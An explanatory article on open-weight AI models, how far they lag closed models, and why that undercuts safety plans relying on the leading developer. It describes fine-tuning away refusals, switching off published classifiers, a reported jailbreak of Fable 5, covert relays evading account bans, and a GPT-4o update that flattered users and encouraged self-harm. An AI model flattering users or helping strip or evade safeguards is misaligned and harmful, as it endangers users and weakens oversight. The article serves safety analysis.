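# Open-weight AI models and the limits of relying on the leading developer for safety

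## What are open-weight models, and what does it mean to rely on the leading developer?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published the weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can run, copy and change the model. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights private, and everyone else uses the model through an app, a website or a programming interface. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on closed models. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Meta in the United States have published weights.

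The difference matters for AI safety because some plans for avoiding an AI catastrophe depend mainly on the leading developer behaving carefully. Open-weight models make such plans less reliable because they follow the best closed models fairly closely, and people who download them can train the safety behaviour out of them. *Open-weight models*, a page of measurements from the research organisation Epoch AI, lists an average lag of four months for early 2026 and a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities for October.

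### Weights, access and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that applies them. The program turns a user's text into numbers, combines these with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over an enormous body of text until those predictions become good. The weights store nearly all of the model's abilities, as well as its tendency to decline certain requests, so anyone who has a copy of the weights has the model.

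The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven levels of access to AI models, the first four of which count as closed. At the first level, the developer keeps the model entirely to itself. At the second, people can use it through a single application, and at the third, customers can build it into their own software through a programming interface. At the fourth, customers can also train a version of the model for their own purposes, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. At the fifth, anyone can download the weights, as with Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. At the last two levels, the developer also releases the training data and code, with or without restrictions on use. Newspapers often call all downloadable models "open source", which is usually wrong because most of their developers withhold the data and training code. The distinction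 matters little for the safety questions discussed here, because a person can run and alter a model without seeing its training data or code.

People usually alter an open-weight model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a comparatively small set of data. Because the weights already work, fine-tuning needs far less data and computing power than the original training did. Bengio and colleagues mention people who adapt models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. The procedure works the same way whatever the examples contain, so someone with the weights can also use it to teach a model to stop refusing requests.

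### Two kinds of safeguard

Some safeguards are built into the weights. The most common is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it also declines harmful requests that were not in its training data. A developer can also filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

System-level safeguards operate outside the model. A classifier, typically a smaller model, reads users' messages and the main model's answers, and blocks what looks dangerous. Staff and software watch accounts for patterns that no single message would reveal, and the developer closes the accounts of people who break the rules. These safeguards depend on every request passing through machines the developer controls.

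Publishing the weights weakens both kinds of safeguard. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans require control over access, and that refusal training, which is retained in the weights, is often easy for anyone who has them to reverse. A developer may publish a classifier alongside its model, but the classifier is a separate program. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that users with access to the model can trivially switch the classifier off.

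A bank or hospital that runs an open-weight model can still add its own filters and monitoring, and Microsoft and NVIDIA warn companies that they may have to, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). The two firms add that open weights alone do not determine how risky a system is, which seems right for a hospital worried about its own mistakes. But that offers little reassurance when the person running the model wants a harmful answer.

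### What a developer can still do after release

Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 shows how quickly a developer can cut off access to a closed model. On June 12, 2026, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and a sister model, Claude Mythos 5, and required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not immediately check users' nationalities, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*. That evening, the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. One greeting got a reply, and the next got an error.

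The withdrawal followed reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic built a new classifier to block that technique and, after the government lifted the controls on June 30, restored the model with the classifier in place. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also raises more false alarms on ordinary programming work. Users did not have to install anything and could not decline the change.

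Monitoring and bans are slower and let more misuse through. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which a classifier blocked a request related to research on making a virus more transmissible. Investigators traced it to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed other AI companies and government authorities. The operator was back within days, and the platform eventually began using more permissive models for requests that Claude would have refused. This is the company's own account, and outsiders cannot tell how much its monitoring misses. Still, each round caused the operator some trouble and helped Anthropic learn what to look for.

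A developer that has published its weights can do almost none of this. OpenAI has released both closed and open-weight models. In April 2025 it updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, and OpenAI cannot recall those copies. It could publish a corrected model, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that such a correction works only where the people building on the old model choose to adopt it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real obstacle for casual wrongdoers, but determined ones can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

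A closed model stays closed only if its developer can keep the weights secure, because theft would have much the same effect as publication. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

### What open weights are good for

Open-weight models also owe a large part of their appeal to the fact that nobody can take them back once they are published. Customers who had built products on Fable 5 lost access to it for more than two weeks because of a dispute they had no part in. AISI lists as one benefit of open weights that they give users a dependable base no provider can alter or retire.

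Open-weight models can also protect privacy. A law firm or a clinic can run one on its own computers without sending clients' papers to an outside company. Users who do this pay only for the computing. AISI found that the open-weight models it tested were much cheaper to run, at advertised prices, than the earlier closed models they matched. Not having to train a model saves even more. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so for most universities, small firms and poorer countries, a published model is the only one of that quality they will be able to take apart and rebuild.

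Open weights also help safety research. Researchers often have to read or change a model's weights to see how it arrives at an answer or how robust a safeguard is, and they normally can't do this through a closed model's interface. AISI says that some of its Model Transparency team's work needs open weights, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. Much of what researchers know about removing safeguards comes from experiments on open-weight models.

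The case for open weights is also political. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists decentralising power among their benefits. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* that the greater risk at present is that government will restrict open models, harming innovation and liberty. Bengio and colleagues allow that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which models are capable enough to be dangerous, and what to do when one is, given that a release cannot be undone.

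### Leader-only strategies

A leader-only strategy is a plan for avoiding catastrophe that works only if careful conduct by the leading developer is enough, whatever others do. The leading developer is the one with the most capable system, counting unreleased systems. Its lead is how far ahead it is, in time, of a specified follower. Leader-only strategies take three main forms.

In one form of this reliance, the leading developer gives defenders time to prepare. People who maintain software or watch for epidemics can use a new capability before anyone can have it without safeguards. They use this interval, which AISI calls preparation time, to repair what the capability could be used to attack.

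In another, the leader uses its lead for safety work. Because it is some months ahead, it can slow down to test and correct its systems without a less careful rival overtaking it.

In the most ambitious form of relying on the leading developer, that developer, or a government working with it, stops others from building or using dangerous systems by using AI that nobody else yet has.

Different as they are, the three share an argument:

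1. The leading developer reaches each dangerous capability first.
2. The leading developer handles that capability safely.
3. Everyone else arrives too late, or with systems too weak, to cause the catastrophe.

If all three statements are true, the catastrophe does not happen, and it makes no difference how careful the other developers are.

The leading developer reaches new capabilities first more or less by definition, and for now the leader appears to be a closed developer. In the cyber evaluations AISI has run since 2023, the most capable models have consistently been closed. Outsiders cannot see unreleased models, but those would normally add to a closed developer's lead.

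How far open-weight models lag behind the leader helps determine what counts as "too late". Whether a lag is long or short depends on what has to happen in the meantime. Suppose defenders get access to a capability *d* months after the leader reaches it and then need *T* months to prepare, while an open-weight model matches the capability *L* months after the leader. The plan to give defenders time succeeds only if *d* + *T* ≤ *L*. The other two forms need a similar comparison, with *T* replaced by the time the safety work or the decisive act takes.

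"Too weak" is harder to define. Some dangers depend on how a follower's model compares with the best one available. A model that finds software flaws is less useful to a criminal if a better one has already found the same flaws and the software's owners have fixed them. Other dangers depend on a fixed level of ability. A follower's model that can lead a novice through making a dangerous pathogen is not too weak, even if the leader has since built something more capable. Its later arrival reduces the danger only if people have used the time to improve defences, such as vaccines or the screening of DNA orders.

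The leading developer can maintain safeguards on the copies it runs on its own servers, but not on an equally capable model that someone else publishes some months later. Even if that model's developer was just as careful and trained it to refuse the same requests, anyone who downloads it can undo that work. So if the lag between the leader and its followers is uncomfortably short, a defender of a leader-only strategy cannot rely on the followers being responsible too. Everyone who holds a copy of an open-weight model would also have to be responsible, whereas a closed model requires this only of the company that runs it.

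The meaning of "safely" also depends on the kind of catastrophe. In misuse, a person intends the harm and the AI system helps. In misalignment, the system pursues aims that its developer or user did not intend. Classifiers and account bans mainly defend against misuse. To deal with misalignment, a developer has to build a system that does not acquire such aims, or contain it if it does, and account bans do neither. A leading developer could therefore handle one of these risks and fail to handle the other.

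The difference between misuse and misalignment also matters for developers behind the leader. If someone removes a model's refusals and it then helps them break into a power company, the harm is misuse, because the model is doing what its user wants. Whether removing refusals also makes a model more likely to pursue aims nobody gave it is a separate empirical question. Misalignment doesn't require a malicious user, so a developer could cause a catastrophe of that kind through carelessness alone. A closed rival a few months behind the leader could do so without publishing anything.

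## How many months do open-weight models trail the best closed models?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models three to ten months behind the best closed models that the public can use. Epoch AI's average of four months is towards the low end. The estimates differ mainly because people use different tests, count from different dates and disagree about what counts as catching up.

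### Lag in months, gap in points

Suppose a chart plots the best closed and open-weight scores to date as two step lines, with the open-weight line lower. The vertical distance between the lines on a given day is the capability gap, in points. The horizontal distance is the capability lag, the time since closed models first reached the current best open-weight score. The two can change separately, since a much better closed model widens the gap immediately but hardly changes the lag. If nobody releases a model for a month, the lag grows by a month while the gap stays the same.

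To measure either distance over several years, researchers need a scale that outlasts individual benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which models get scores. Most benchmarks become too easy within years or even months, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes a statistical way to place models and benchmarks on one numerical scale even if two models never took the same test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works this way. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that the index gives each benchmark two numbers: a difficulty *D*, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope *a*, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model of capability *C* should then score about

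1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

on that benchmark. The fitting procedure looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores.

Only the differences between ECI scores are meaningful. Epoch AI treats the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. METR, a research organisation, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. When the index launched, a 5-point difference in ECI corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, a model 8 points ahead can manage tasks about three times as long. Scores also shift when new results come in, so it is only safe to compare models within one edition of the index. OpenAI's o3, for example, had about 144 points in the October 2025 edition and 147 in the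 May 2026 edition.

### How Epoch AI arrives at four months

For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI went through every day from 1 January to 28 May and did the same thing for each:

1. Take the open-weight model with the highest ECI score among those already released.
2. Go back through the models that have held the overall record, and find the most recent date on which the record holder was not significantly better than this open-weight model.
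3. Count the days since that date.

The daily counts average four months.

ECI scores are estimates, so a model may score slightly below another only because of the tests it happened to take. To judge whether a gap is significant, Epoch AI creates bootstrap samples by drawing at random from the real benchmark scores with replacement, so some scores appear several times in a sample and others not at all. It refits the whole index to each sample and counts the open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if it scores higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the samples.

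Each comparison takes both models' scores from the same sample. An odd mix of tests in a sample may push all the scores up or down together, and comparing the models within that sample removes this shared error.

The 5% rule favors open-weight models, since one that scores lower in 94 out of 100 samples still counts as matching the closed model. If Epoch AI instead requires the open-weight model to have a strictly higher score, the average lag grows to six months. Measuring the gap in points requires no such rule, because release dates are known exactly. The average gap is 8 points (90% interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

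Six months also fits the 8 points better. On the same edition of the index, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.7 in March 2026, a rise of 7.7 points in seven months. At that pace, 8 points take about seven months. So four months is best read as the shortest lag consistent with the scores, and six is probably the better central estimate.

The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scores 151.6, above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025. Counting strictly from Gemini 3 Pro's release, Kimi K2.6 was 153 days behind, or about five months. It scored about 6 points below GPT-5.4 Pro, the best closed model available that day. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4, and the gap rose to almost 8 points even though the lag had grown by only three days.

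The lag can also fall suddenly. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.5, scored 148.2 and never matched GPT-5. The strict lag measured with that model was more than eight months on 19 April. Kimi K2.6 cut it to five months the next day. A figure for one day therefore depends heavily on which developers released models that week, which is a good reason to average over several months.

Kimi K2.6 may well have counted as level with Gemini 3 Pro under the 5% rule, which would make its lag shorter than five months. The two models score less than 2 points apart, and their uncertainty ranges (148.4 to 159.3 and 150.8 to 161.4) largely overlap. The overlap isn't enough to confirm a tie, because the rule depends on how often one model beats the other within the same sample.

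### Longer lags on private tests

Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the true gap, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions the evaluators keep secret, than on public ones.

One way to measure the lag without a common scale is to set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measure the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model passing each one. A 2026 analysis of this kind covered 17 benchmarks and about 110 threshold crossings. Open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones.

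The count is rough because many of the older scores come from the developers themselves, and because someone has to judge, for each crossing, whether a model missing from the benchmark would have reached the score sooner. Some of the private benchmarks are also not fully private. OpenAI has had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and evaluators have run the semi-private puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmarks through closed developers' services. If this exposure helped closed models, the lag measured on private benchmarks is too long. But the exposure would have to account for several months of that lag to remove the difference between private and public benchmarks.

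The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a similar gap when it evaluated one open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. On CAISI's tests, the model was about eight months behind the frontier, performing like GPT-5, which was about that old. In DeepSeek's own results, it was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has a capability θ*ᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the model solves the task with probability

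*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)))

CAISI fits the same curve as the ECI, but with one slope for all tasks. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, weighting each field equally, and drew trend lines for American and Chinese models from 16 benchmarks and 35 models. Every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Opus 4.6 therefore had about three times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task, and GPT-5.5 had more than ten times DeepSeek's odds.

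DeepSeek and CAISI could disagree so much because the gap between the models varied widely from test to test. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched or slightly beat Opus 4.6 on three mathematics competitions and on FrontierScience, a set of science problems. It was one percentage point behind on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. On PortBench, a private test of translating programs from one programming language to another, V4 Pro solved 44% and Opus 4.6 solved 60%. On the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%.

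The eight-month figure is open to several criticisms. CAISI belongs to a government that regards China as a competitor in AI. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop those on which DeepSeek scored well, but it still chose the benchmarks. Strong models score so close to the maximum on the mathematics tests that the tests reveal little about the gaps between those models. Much of the measured lag must therefore come from the other fields, and two of those, abstract reasoning and cyber security, have only one benchmark each. DeepSeek's cyber score is an estimate from a subset of the tasks. Outsiders cannot yet check PortBench, which CAISI built and has not described in detail. CAISI's statistical model assumes that all tasks separate strong AI models from weak ones equally sharply, which is simpler than the evidence warrants, although CAISI found that the model predicts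 well.

These objections make the eight-month estimate less precise, but they don't suggest that it is an artefact. On two private tests of quite different skills, DeepSeek falls far behind a model that it matches on public tests. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on another kind of task, reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture during assembly.

### The latest count

The most recent general estimate is much shorter. On 3 December 2026, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and another 29 days had passed since then. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

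Raschka measures the gap from the first publicly available closed model that matched or exceeded the open-weight model's score. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that was Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September. Except when scores tie exactly, this is the same as the strict version of Epoch AI's rule, so his three-month gap should be compared with Epoch's strict average of six months rather than its headline figure of four.

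Raschka also used a different index, the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It uses the exam-question approach to keep one scale over time, whereas the company's older Intelligence Index changes its mix of evaluations from version to version. The Progress Index therefore suits his chart, which goes back to May 2024. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 337 points on it, and Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model on 3 December, has 368. These points can't be compared with ECI points.

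The estimated lag depends heavily on the choice of index. scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3, from July 2026, was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier on the Intelligence Index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score that he worked out himself from early results. Raschka puts the same model 95 days, or about three months, behind at release. scaling01 prefers the ECI because tests of agents and short programming problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and because the Intelligence Index ignores how hard each test is. He regards the Intelligence Index as a measure of everyday usefulness. If he is right, a short lag on it is good news for a firm choosing a cheap model, but a weaker guide to what the most capable models can do.

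Two further estimates fall in between. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used data from 17 June 2026 and put GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, 3.4 months behind on the Intelligence Index. Mozilla, the developer of Firefox, fitted curves to METR's time horizons and got 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described Mozilla's report as partly advocacy.

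| Estimate | Date of data | Index or tests | Rule | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 1 January to 28 May 2026 | ECI | Last date on which the record holder was not significantly better | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, strict | 1 January to 28 May 2026 | ECI | As above, but the open-weight model must have the higher score | 6 months on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | Its own suite, partly private | Capability compared with the trend of leading US models | About 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
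| Threshold crossings | 2026 | 17 benchmarks | First closed crossing to first open-weight crossing | 8–10 months private, 4–6 public |
| yaroslavvb | 17 June 2026 | Intelligence Index v4.1 | First closed model to match or exceed the score | 3.4 months (GLM-5.2) |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Preliminary ECI | Between the nearest US models above and below | 4.4–5.3 months (Kimi K3) |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | 1 September 2026 | METR time horizons | Distance between fitted curves | 4.4 months |
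| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Progress Index v1 | First public closed model to match or exceed the score | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

Epoch AI's list of its open-weights work, which runs to the end of October 2026, includes no general estimate newer than May's. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have shortened the lag on the ECI too, but the three-month figure comes from one index and covers one model a month after its release, which is not enough to replace the six-month average.

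### Why the figures differ

The most important reason is probably that developers train their models towards public tests. A developer can train a model on tasks like those in a public benchmark, or keep adjusting it until its score goes up, and the score then rises faster than the ability it is supposed to measure. All developers have some incentive to do this, but Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do it more aggressively, though that is an inference from the pattern of scores.

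Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. scaling01 noticed that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic tasks and that none tested serious mathematics. Kimi K3 later scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on FrontierMath.

Hosting problems could instead make the lag look longer, especially on private tests. Evaluators do not want to send private questions to a developer who might train on them, so they often run Chinese open-weight models through other companies that promise not to keep the data. Those companies sometimes set a model up badly, which makes it perform a little worse than it should. But CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud hardware under its own control, reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA Diamond to check the set-up, and still found an eight-month lag. Bad hosting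 can't explain that lag, though it may explain part of the difference in other evaluations.

Claude Mythos Preview suggests how much unreleased models can add to the leader's lead. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026 within a restricted programme called Project Glasswing. The company's staff had been able to use a version since 24 February, although scaling01 warns that it may have differed from the one launched in April. He puts Mythos Preview's ECI score at about 161. The public first had access to a closed model of about that strength on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, with a score of 160. A count based on public models therefore starts three and a half months after Anthropic's staff may have had the capability.

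For a plan that relies on the leading developer, the direction in which the lag is measured matters just as much. All the lags in the table are backward-looking. They measure how much earlier closed models reached the level of an existing open-weight model. A forward-looking lag is the time until an open-weight model matches today's best closed model, which nobody can measure until it happens.

The time an open-weight model takes to match a particular closed model can differ greatly from how far it trails the best closed model on release. TIME reported that Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. But when Llama 3.1 came out, it was only 71 days behind by Raschka's count, and Epoch AI rated it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time. Closed models had improved slowly since GPT-4, from about 126 to 130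 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so a single release eliminated a lead that had lasted more than a year. If closed models had improved quickly over those 16 months, Llama 3.1 would have taken just as long to match GPT-4 but would have been much further behind the frontier.

Defenders who need time to prepare depend on the forward-looking lag, which is *L* in the condition *d* + *T* ≤ *L*. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated this lag for Mythos Preview by extending the trend lines of Chinese developers, whose leading models are mostly open-weight. Moonshot's trend would reach Mythos Preview's level 8.6 months after the April launch, and the trend for all Chinese models would reach it after 11 months. Both estimates are longer than the backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months that he calculated for Kimi K3 in the same article.

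The forecast now looks slightly too long. According to Raschka, the first public closed model to reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's score was Claude Fable 5.1, so Kimi K3.1 Pro must have outscored Claude Fable 5. If this holds on both the Progress Index and the ECI, an open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview's level on 4 November, about seven months after the launch and a little over eight months after Anthropic's staff first had access. This estimate rests on one case and mixes two indices, but it is more useful to defenders than the figure of 64 days.

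The choice of release date makes a smaller difference. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights for 4 November (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Counting to the first date gives a lag of 52 days instead of 64. The later date is the right one for questions about safeguards, because until then Moonshot could still monitor users and close accounts. Twelve days hardly matter here, but if a developer kept a model behind its own service for several months before publishing the weights, counting to the first date would make its open weights look much closer to the frontier than they were.

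Most people who download a leading open-weight model cannot run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up needs 64 or more specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware. On the scale in Mozilla's report, the best open-weight model that fits on one server is 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on one chip is 23 points below. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. A person with one good computer is therefore further behind than the table suggests. The published lags are about right for a government or a well-funded criminal group, which can rent the machines.

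### Has the lag grown or shrunk since 2023?

The lag is almost certainly shorter than it was in 2023 and early 2024. Open-weight models took about 14 months to match GPT-4 on the ECI, where Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V2 as the model that caught up, and about 16 months according to the 2024 report that credited Llama 3.1 405B. TIME wrote in November 2024 that this report put open models about a year behind in general. Epoch AI wrote a few months later that the lag had varied by benchmark, from 6 months on GPQA Diamond to 20 months on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge.

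DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was one of the first open-weight reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It came out about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. On a set of hard competition mathematics problems, Epoch AI found R1 only 2 percentage points behind the best closed model. But on WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, R1 did not catch up with OpenAI's reasoning models. Eleven months after o1-preview, no open-weight model had matched its advance on those tasks, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a discussion of the benchmark's results from 2025.

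Since then the trend has been unclear. In October 2025 Epoch AI reported an average lag of 3.5 months for the period since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3, and a gap of 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The May 2026 figures of four months and 8 points are slightly higher, but both lie well within the old intervals, and the method changed in between. The older estimate averaged the lag over ECI levels, while the newer one averages it over days, which gives more weight to long waits without an open-weight release.

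Other measurements conflict on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The threshold crossings on 17 benchmarks show that the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. Tom's Hardware reports Mozilla's calculation that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in roughly a year. In July 2026, scaling01 got different answers from different indexes. His trend lines for Chinese and American models cross in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but never on the ECI.

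The lags at release in Raschka's series show no steady trend either. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64, while Amazon Ergo, released less than a month after Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 175 days behind. The lag had clearly fallen from more than a year to well under one by early 2025, but these methods cannot detect whether it has since changed by a month or two.

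## Is the lag the same for dangerous capabilities?

In cyber security, the lag is roughly the same as the general lag. Most estimates from 2026 are between four and seven months, and they tend to be shorter for brief, self-contained tasks than for attacks that take many steps. For biology and chemistry, we found no estimate of the lag in months.

A plan to give defenders time depends on these specific lags, because a model can be close to the frontier in mathematics and still be poor at breaking into computers. DeepSeek's models showed this pattern in September 2025, when CAISI compared three of them with four American models. The American models were only slightly ahead on science questions. In software engineering and cyber security, the best American model solved 20 to 80% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*. On Cybench,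 a set of hacking exercises, GPT-5 scored 74% and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*.

### Short tasks and long attacks

In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of the cyber lag, using narrow tasks and simulated networks. A narrow task calls for one skill, such as exploiting a flaw in a website, breaking weak cryptography or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI used 70 of its 96 narrow tasks to include older models in the comparison. Of these, 18 require technical ability but little knowledge of security, 25 require one to three years of experience in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt.

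The simulated networks, called cyber ranges, test whether a model can plan and carry out a whole attack without help. On a range called The Last Ones, the model starts with a foothold in a company's network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex from February. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both open-weight models lagged further behind on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model for cyber.

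Overall, AISI puts the lag at four to seven months. That range fits GLM-5.2 but is low for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose lag on the long attack was at least seven months. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. Those earlier tests were internal, so outsiders can't verify that the lag has shortened.

AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it did not adapt its set-up to maximise their performance. It also warns that the result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump in cyber capability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The closed models that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched all came out before that jump.

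The open-weight models' price advantage varied widely. At advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. For the price of one Opus run, someone could attempt The Last Ones about 70 times with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But extra attempts help only if the model has some chance of succeeding, and AISI's results suggest that DeepSeek V4 Pro usually got stuck early.

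CAISI also estimated a lag of about four months in cyber for GLM-5.2. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's cyber capabilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6, and its overall capabilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which puts it about six months behind in general. DeepSeek's models were weakest in cyber and software the year before, which suggests that the relationship between the two lags depends on the developer as well as the field.

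GLM-5.2 still trails the newest closed models by a wide margin on CTF-Archive, a set of difficult hacking puzzles. It solved 39%, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48%, Mythos Preview 66% and GPT-5.5 just over 70%. The gap is smaller on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, where GLM-5.2 scored 91%, about the same as Opus 4.8 and four points less than GPT-5.5.

CAISI switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards for these capability tests, which ordinary users cannot do. An open-weight model that is four months behind may therefore be the most capable model an attacker can use without such safeguards.

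### Kimi K3 and the hardest tasks

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. One of their tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn each flaw into an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do something it should not. The benchmark awards credit for 16 capabilities, from easier ones such as crashing the program to the hardest, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.

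*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports scores of 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's separate report gives GLM-5.2 21%, so differences of a few points mean little. Kimi K3 did not reach the top level, arbitrary code execution, on any of the 41 tasks, whereas the strongest closed models reached it on an average of 20.

Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven runs out of ten.

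UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network used for testing is easier to attack than most real targets because it has no human defenders or defensive software, its designers deliberately left a route through it, and models aren't penalized for actions that would set off alarms.

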